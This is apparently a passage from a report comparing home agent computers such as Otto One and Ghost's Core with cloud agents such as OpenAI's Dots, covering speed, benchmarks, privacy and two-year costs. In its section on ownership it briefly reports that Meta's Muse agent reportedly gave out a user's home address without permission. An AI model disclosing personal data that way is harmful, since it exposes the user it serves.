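In the earlier dentist appointment example, the agent starts with 20,000 tokens and takes twelve steps. Suppose it writes 300 tokens at each step and gets back 1,500 tokens of web pages or calendar entries. On the HX 370, the dense model would take almost six minutes to read and 15 minutes to write, while the mixture-of-experts model would finish the whole task in about five minutes.

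This assumes that the software keeps the intermediate results from earlier steps, so the model reads only what is new. If it reread everything at each step, the dense model would spend 50 minutes just reading. Good local software avoids this within one task, but an owner running several agents at once would need memory for each agent's context.

### Ghost's Core and larger machines

Ghost's Core has less memory for the model than the Otto Pro, but that memory is much faster. According to TechRadar's *Teen founder reveals 'personal AI computer' for running local agents*, the Core has an Nvidia RTX Pro 4000 graphics card with 24 GB of memory and another 64 GB of ordinary DDR5 for the rest of the computer. Ghost preinstalls three models, including Qwen3.8-27B and the slightly larger Gemma-4-31B. The Core costs $1,000 more than the most expensive Otto Pro.

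In AMD's test of a 32 GB graphics card, Qwen3.8-27B generated up to 51.8 tokens per second. At that speed, the 3,600 tokens in the dentist example would take a little over a minute. This is only a rough guide, since Nvidia's card may be somewhat faster or slower, but the Core should be several times as fast as an Otto Pro with any model that fits on the card.

The Core's main limitation is how much fits on its card. With an 18 GB model loaded, about 6 GB remains, enough for roughly 90,000 tokens of context if nothing else uses the card. A 60 GB mixture-of-experts model would fit in the 96 GB Otto Pro but not on the Core's card. The Core could keep part of such a model in its ordinary memory, but it would then lose much of its speed advantage.

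Ghost rates the Core at 770 TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, and AMD rates the Ryzen AI 7 350 at up to 66. TOPS measure computing power, which helps with reading, and companies may count operations at different levels of precision, so the Core doesn't necessarily write twelve times as fast.

Computers that combine large memory with higher speed cost more. Engadget's *AMD prices its Ryzen AI Halo PC at $3,999* (2026) describes a small AMD computer with 128 GB of memory. TechRadar's *Somehow, this $6,399 mini PC is the bargain pick, but why?* reports that GMKtec's EVO-X5 Pro costs $6,399 and has 192 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. GMKtec says it can run models with 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes 160 GB, which is all the memory the machine can allocate to graphics. That leaves no room for context, so the claim must depend on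 tighter compression or on using the rest of the memory too.

### How good are models of this size?

Models that fit on an Otto Pro have become surprisingly good at agent tasks. The table shows Qwen's results for Qwen3.8-27B, its predecessor of the same size, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting. Opus 4.6 was a leading cloud model in February 2026.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
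|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 84.3 | 63.9 | 72.7 |
| Long office tasks (CoWorkBench) | 70.7 | 61.0 | 68.2 |
| Working in a command line (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 73.0 | 63.4 | 78.2 |
| Writing a whole code repository (NL2Repo-Bench) | 42.3 | 36.2 | 47.6 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to a personal agent. In both, the small model beats one that was among the best in the world six months earlier. Qwen created CoWorkBench, so Qwen's developers may have known better than Anthropic's how to score well on it. OSWorld is an established test from outside the company, and the small model's lead on it is larger.

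The best cloud models have also improved. Qwen's largest model in the same generation scores 86.6 on Terminal Bench 2.1, compared with 73.0 for the small one. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and at 4 bits would need 1,200 GB of memory, more than twelve times what the biggest Otto Pro has. MindStudio's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B Benchmarks vs Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol* finds that even the large Qwen trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on most agent tasks, and Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model.

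An Otto Pro may also do slightly worse than the table suggests. The scores are probably for the uncompressed model, and compression to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The 96 GB version could hold the uncompressed model but, with DDR5-5600, would generate fewer than two tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters are much faster but generally less capable than dense models of similar total size.

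### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability grow when a job has several parts. Suppose an overnight job has three parts, each as hard as a typical Terminal Bench task, and a failure in any part spoils the result. A model that succeeds on 73% of such tasks would finish the job 39% of the time, while one that succeeds on 86.6% would finish it 65% of the time. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so the actual figures may be higher, but the gap would probably remain.

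On Agents' Last Exam, a set of very demanding tasks, Qwen3.8-27B completed 20.4% on the first attempt but earned an average score of 42.9, so it often finished part of a task. The owner may still find a half-finished report useful, but an agent that stops partway through changing a flight may leave the owner worse off than if it had never started.

Qwen3.8-27B reasons in text before it answers, and Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning for agent tasks. At 4 tokens per second, using all of them would take 18 hours. Few tasks would come close to that, but even 5,000 tokens would take about 20 minutes. The owner can set the model to reason less, though Qwen warns that this can lead to more failures and retries, and so to a longer wait overall.

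Otto Pro is best suited to jobs that can run overnight. With the dense model, it could write about 115,000 tokens in eight hours, easily enough to summarise a day's mail and draft some replies. For harder jobs, the owner could use a cloud model, if Otto lets them choose a model for each task and they don't mind sending that task's text to a provider. Local models should also improve, as the jump from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 suggests, and a better model of the same size would run on the same box at about the same speed.

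## Otto One compared with a home-built machine, rival boxes and cloud agents

Several companies sell agent computers for less than Otto does, anyone can install OpenClaw on an ordinary mini PC, and OpenAI and Meta run agents for their customers in the cloud. Otto promotes Otto One as the first specialised computer for AI agents, as *Otto представляет Otto One* reports, and argues that people should run agents on hardware they own.

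### Was Otto One the first?

Companies were announcing computers for agents about eight months before Otto One's launch. These are the closest earlier products.

| Product | Announced | Price | Form | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Intern | By about March 2026 | $249 for its successor | Pyramid-shaped box | Cloud |
| Perplexity Personal Computer | March 2026 | $200 a month, plus a Mac mini | Software | Cloud |
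| ClawGo | March 2026 | $249 | Handheld with a screen | Probably the cloud |
| Zettlab Agent Computer | By April 2026 | Not given | Box without a screen | Partly on the device |
| Solode Neo | May 2026 | $399 | Mini PC | Mainly the cloud |
| Otto One | November 2026 | $599 | Box without a screen | Cloud |

The original Intern, made by Autonomous, a company better known for desks and office chairs, is a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory in a 3D-printed case. It boots straight into OpenClaw, and its owner talks to the agent through Telegram, Slack or Discord. It must have been on sale by about March, because Intern 2 came out six months later, according to It's FOSS's *Talk to This Glowing Pyramid on Your Desk*, and New Atlas' *Autonomous Intern review* mentions Intern 2 but calls GPT-5.5 OpenAI's latest model. The review therefore predates GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

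The Solode Neo's hardware is the most similar to Otto One's. Fagioli (2026), in *SOLAI Launches $399 Solode Neo Linux AI Computer*, describes a small PC with an Intel N150, a low-power chip of the same class as Otto One's. It runs SOLAI's own Linux-based operating system, and SOLAI promoted it for agents that run all the time. The Neo costs $200 less than the cheaper Otto One and has 4 GB more memory, but half the storage.

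Zettlab's computer is the strongest counterexample, because it too has no screen and is controlled from a phone. It also does some work that Otto One can't. DIGITIMES describes it as a combined PC and home file storage device that uses local models to find a scene in a video library or a document by its meaning.

Perplexity, an AI search company, calls its product Personal Computer, but The Next Web (2026) points out that it is software. It runs on a dedicated Mac mini and uses 20 leading models through Perplexity's servers, according to TechRadar's *'AI is the Computer'*. The customer gets much the same arrangement as with Otto One, an always-on machine at home and the model elsewhere, but a software product doesn't disprove a claim about hardware.

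Otto One's presale began around May or June, after the Intern, ClawGo and Zettlab's machine had all appeared, so the claim doesn't hold even if Otto One is dated from its presale instead of its launch.

Otto may be the first company to combine a screenless agent computer with its own operating system and its own end-to-end encrypted phone app. The Intern relies on messaging services. Telegram's bots, Slack and Discord don't encrypt text chats end to end, so those companies can read what the owner tells the agent. Otto's app is more private if its encryption works as described.

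The hardware is an ordinary mini PC. In a second announcement, ClawGo (2026) argued that this kind of device is only the visible layer of the product, and that the important part is the "harness", the software that manages an agent's memory and permissions and restarts it after a failure. That description fits Otto OS, but it also raises the question of why the software needs a $599 box when Perplexity sells something similar for a computer that customers buy elsewhere.

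Other sellers make equally broad claims, so buyers can ignore the word "first" in this market. Panda advertises the "world's first personal AI computer", though it won't ship until December 2027. Auren promises "the first computer built purposely for AI" and is still collecting email addresses for its launch.

### The argument for owning the machine

Otto gives three reasons to buy a box. An agent has to be on all the time, it should work on a machine separate from its owner's laptop, and its memory and logins should stay under the owner's control. Otto doesn't argue that buying costs less than renting over time, but its competitors do. ClawBox, a €549 screenless agent computer, is advertised as saving more than €600 over four years, and a vice president at Tiiny AI told DIGITIMES that local agents avoid long-term token costs.

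A personal agent needs a machine that stays on, but the user doesn't have to own it. OpenAI's Dots keep working on a task when the customer's computer is off (FrenchWeb, *Derrière les Dots, OPEN AI recadre ses prix*). Otto One, rival boxes and home-built machines all stop when the home's power or broadband fails.

One advantage of a machine at home is that it can reach the household's own devices more easily than a data centre can. The New Atlas reviewer had just moved into a house full of unlabelled network cables and another person's smart switches, alarms and cameras. The agent on the Intern scanned the network and helped identify everything, cutting a job of several days to a few hours. A Dot could do this only through a computer in the house that its user had connected to it.

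ClawBox also points out that websites see the household's internet address instead of a data centre's. This probably helps with less strict sites, but ClawBox's promise of "no blocks" goes too far, because sites can also recognise automated behaviour, and some ban agents outright.

Dots and Muse run on virtual computers in the cloud (Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*), so they are as separate from the user's laptop as an Otto One is. Keeping an agent separate at home doesn't require new hardware either. In the small print of its post on agent computers, AMD accepts a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, as an alternative to a clean PC. Anyone with a desktop already left on all day could set one up for free.

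The more useful advice in the same small print is to keep the agent out of primary accounts and create new ones for it. This protects users more than moving the agent to another machine does, and it works with a Dot, an Otto One or a Raspberry Pi. OpenAI also plans to give each Dot its own email address, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, so people could forward it single messages instead of giving it access to their whole mailbox.

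Otto One's most contested premise is that it keeps the agent under the owner's control. One reader replying to Fagioli objected that if the model runs elsewhere, a box on the desk adds practically nothing to privacy or security compared with a cheap rented server. Otto One's model provider does read everything the agent sends it, but it receives the text for one task at a time, while the saved memory and the logins stay on the box. With a Dot, OpenAI supplies the model, the computer and the memory, so one company has all of it.

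Dot and a home-built OpenClaw machine give users different control over what the agent remembers. Engadget reports that Dot users can ask it not to use a piece of information, but to erase anything it has retained they have to delete the whole Dot. On an OpenClaw machine, the notes are files that the owner can open and edit. Otto hasn't described how owners of its machine can correct a single memory.

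Switching services is also harder with a cloud agent. Cohen observes in *Agents at Home* that people can easily cancel the subscription, but it is hard to leave behind the personal context the agent has built up over months. Someone who owns the machine can change the model and keep the memory. This seems the best reason to own one, and it will grow stronger the longer people use their agents.

Owning a box doesn't prevent every kind of leak, though. Wright mentions that Muse reportedly gave out a user's home address without permission. An agent on an Otto One could do the same if it knew the address. Customers may also misunderstand what they have bought. A ClawBox page quotes one who is glad to have an assistant that "doesn't send my data to big tech". The same page invites people to connect Claude, GPT and Gemini, so the quote is accurate only if that customer uses local models.

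Owning the hardware doesn't guarantee control of it either. The New Atlas reviewer tried to get full access to the Intern's software and cut it off from Autonomous's servers, and it stopped working. He had to ask the company for a copy of the software and start again. A mini PC with OpenClaw doesn't depend on its seller in this way. Ghost's $3,499 Core falls between the two, as Ghost promises it will keep running if the company closes, according to TechRadar's *Teen founder reveals 'personal AI computer'*.

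### What a bare mini PC costs now

TechPowerUp reported the launch of the Zircon, a $199 mini PC with a three-year warranty and the same N95 chip, 8 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage as the cheaper Otto One. At those prices, Otto charges $400 more for its software and design, or $280 more if the customer prepays.

But that price predates the 2026 memory shortage. A reader replying to Fagioli in May reported that a mini PC bought for $300 was by then worth $200 more. If the Zircon's price had also risen by two-thirds, it would cost about $330. This estimate relies on one person's report, but it falls within the $150 to $399 range that Starry Hope lists for PCs with this chip, and below the $399 price of a Solode Neo. New Atlas found a Raspberry Pi kit for $190.

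The price difference between a $330 bare PC and an Otto One shrinks to $269, or $149 with prepayment. The shortage has made Otto's price look more reasonable than it would have a year earlier. Otto must also pay more for memory, unless it bought its supply early.

### What the model costs

Most owners will spend more on the model than on the box. The model's cost depends heavily on how the provider charges for text that the agent resends at each step. Providers usually store this text for a while and charge a lower "cached" rate for it.

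The dentist appointment from earlier starts with 20,000 tokens and takes twelve steps, with 1,800 new tokens added between steps. The model receives 358,800 tokens in all, of which 39,800 are new and the other 89% are repeats. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a similar figure from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. More than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to hundreds of models, come from cached prompts.

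The table uses two price lists. Since 1 December 2026, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has priced its Namazu model at $1.90 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $6 for output. Namazu specialises in Japanese, so it is here only as an example of a mid-priced model. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens for input and $30 for output when New Atlas reviewed the Intern. The calculation assumes that OpenAI discounts cached text as steeply as Sakana does. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the GPT-5.5 column represents an expensive model from mid-2026.

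| Part of the task | Namazu | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 39,800 tokens of new input | $0.076 | $0.199 |
| 319,000 tokens of cached input | $0.096 | $0.252 |
| 3,600 tokens of output | $0.022 | $0.108 |
| One appointment | $0.19 | $0.56 |

Without the discount, the appointment would cost $0.70 with Namazu, over three times as much. These estimates are also low for a model that reasons before it acts, because Sakana charges for reasoning as output. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each step would add $0.07 with Namazu and $0.36 at GPT-5.5's rates.

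Prices can change quickly, too. Until the end of November, Sakana charged half as much for input and a third less for output, so the same appointment cost about 10 cents. An owner who pays by the token has to pay such increases or switch models.

### Two years of light and heavy use

Suppose a light user gives the agent three tasks of this size a day, perhaps a morning briefing and two errands, and a heavy user gives it 30. Over two years, the light user would spend about $420 on Namazu or $1,220 at GPT-5.5's rates, and the heavy user ten times as much. Electricity for a machine that constantly draws 15 watts would add only $53 over the same period, assuming a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

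| Option | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Otto One ($599) with Namazu | $1,070 | $4,880 |
| Otto One ($599) with GPT-5.5 | $1,880 | $12,890 |
| Mini PC ($330) with Namazu | $810 | $4,610 |
| Mini PC ($330) with GPT-5.5 | $1,610 | $12,620 |
| OpenAI's Dots | $480 | $2,400 to $12,000 |

The figures for Otto One leave out the fixed monthly fee that Otto reportedly charges people who bring their own API keys, because *Otto представляет Otto One* doesn't give the amount. Each $5 a month would add $120 over two years. A $10 monthly fee would add more than half to what the light user pays for Namazu, but about 6% to the heavy user's bill. People who buy model use through the Otto app don't pay this fee, but they would need to compare Otto's token prices with the provider's own.

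For light use, a Dot is clearly cheaper than the $599 Otto One. OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan in December 2026, and a subscriber's first Dot costs nothing extra. Many potential Otto customers already pay for ChatGPT. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports more than 100 million paying subscribers.

A light user may never recoup the price of an Otto One. Electricity and tokens for Namazu cost $19.80 a month, 20 cents less than a Plus subscription. With the $10-a-month MiniMax plan that the Hugging Face researcher recommended, the monthly saving would rise to about $7.80. The owner of a $330 mini PC would then break even after three and a half years, and the owner of a $599 Otto One after more than six, not counting Otto's fee. The cheapest option is a $190 Raspberry Pi kit with the MiniMax plan, which would cost about $450 over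 two years, including electricity, slightly less than the Dot.

Heavy use is harder to compare because OpenAI doesn't publish its limits. Chatting with a Dot was unlimited on the more expensive plans, but the jobs it does count towards the customer's allowance. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on Dots, told Engadget that daily caps differ between Plus and Pro, but he didn't give the numbers. Engadget's writer used a Dot on Pro for a few weeks and never reached a limit. Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month, according to Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you*. If 30 tasks a day fit into the $100 plan, the Dot would cost about half as much as an Otto One with Namazu. If they needed the $500 plan, the Otto One with Namazu would be much cheaper, though its model is weaker.

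Muse's price is less certain. Cohen writes that every major personal agent has settled on $20 a month, which would make Muse cost the same $480 over two years. That wasn't true of Dots, which required a plan of at least $100 a month when they launched, so the figure is only a rough guide to what Meta charges. The app is free to download, and the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, The Indian Express reports. That is more than 180 times the 15,000 units that Otto reported for its first six months. Meta's agent has reached far more people, though a free download is a much smaller commitment than even a $20 deposit.

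Perplexity's product is expensive. At its launch price, two years of the required subscription cost $4,800, and the recommended Mac mini then added about $599, according to Martin Cid Magazine. The subscription includes other services and 10,000 credits a month for agent tasks. Perplexity also offered a cloud-only version on its $20 monthly plan, a tenth of the price of the plan that put the agent on a machine at home.

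### Will the rented price last?

Buyers of an agent computer might reasonably expect subscriptions to become more expensive. FrenchWeb reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because customers used it more than expected. OpenAI's spending on inference reportedly quadrupled that year, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. Agents add to these costs because one short instruction can start hours of work. When OpenAI launched Dots, it reorganised its subscriptions to limit use more tightly and charge extra for speed.

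Plus would still be cheaper for light users even after a large price increase. If it doubled to $40 a month after a year, two years would cost $720, which is $350 less than an Otto One with Namazu. The price would have to rise to almost $70 a month in the second year for the two to cost the same. A tighter limit on what a Dot may do each day could matter more than the price.

Owning a box makes it easier to use bargains on models. The New Atlas reviewer connected the Intern to a large Chinese model that was free during a preview of about a month, and used half a billion tokens. He valued them at $15,000, using GPT-5.5's rate for output. But agents use most of their tokens to reread text, which is charged at a lower rate, and with the mix in the dentist example the same tokens would have cost about $770. By that estimate, he still saved more than the price of an Otto One in a few weeks because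 he was free to change models.

Box makers can also subsidise tokens. According to New Atlas, Autonomous gave Intern owners 10 million free tokens a day, or 50 million a day for $20 a month. The heavy user above needs about 11 million a day. If the $20 plan applies to Intern 2, two years of heavy use would cost about $780 including the machine, far less than any other option here. The same work would cost $176 a month at Namazu's rates, so Autonomous must be using much cheaper models for most of it or expecting few owners to come near the limit. Autonomous raised the free allowance from 3 million tokens a day within months and could lower it as quickly.

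### The case for paying more

An Otto One costs $269 more than a bare mini PC. The extra money pays for someone else to choose the software, connect the services and keep everything up to date. For a person who values an hour at $30, that is a fair price if it saves nine hours over two years.

It could easily save that much. Chip spent about $1,500 on hardware and, in *OpenClaw Review*, described a steep learning curve and advised anyone who wants a finished product to skip OpenClaw. The Hugging Face researcher had to find an old Linux laptop, track down missing software and struggle with installation tools to update the small Nvidia computer that ran the agent. Tinkering also uses tokens. The New Atlas reviewer needed 166 million tokens, worth about $260 by the calculation above, to get the Intern working as he wanted. These were all enthusiasts with unusual ambitions. A plain installation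 on a mini PC is easier, but someone who has never typed a command into a terminal might still not finish it.

Otto's updates may be worth more than its setup. Someone with a home-built machine can set Linux to install security fixes automatically, but agent software changes so quickly that an update may break the connection to a calendar or change how approvals work. Otto can test a new version on its own machines before sending it to customers. It could also warn thousands of owners at once about a dangerous flaw, while someone with a home-built machine has to hear about it and act. It will take a year or two of updates to see whether Otto does this well.

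People who don't want to build a machine have cheaper choices than Otto One. The New Atlas reviewer had OpenClaw running on the original Intern within ten minutes. Intern 2 costs $350 less than Otto One and adds a microphone and speaker, so its owner can talk to it across a room. But it has less memory and storage than Otto One and lacks Otto's encrypted app. A customer who cares mostly about convenience would probably be happier with Intern 2 or a Dot.

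Otto One best suits someone who wants to keep the agent's memory at home and change models freely, doesn't trust messaging services with the agent's instructions, and doesn't want to maintain a Linux computer. Cohen cites a survey by the investment bank Oppenheimer in which only 8% of US consumers would trust Meta with their passwords. Otto One buyers must still decide whether to trust a new company in New York with the software that stores theirs. Customers can return Intern 2 or ClawBox within 30 days, long enough to find out whether they have regular work for an agent.
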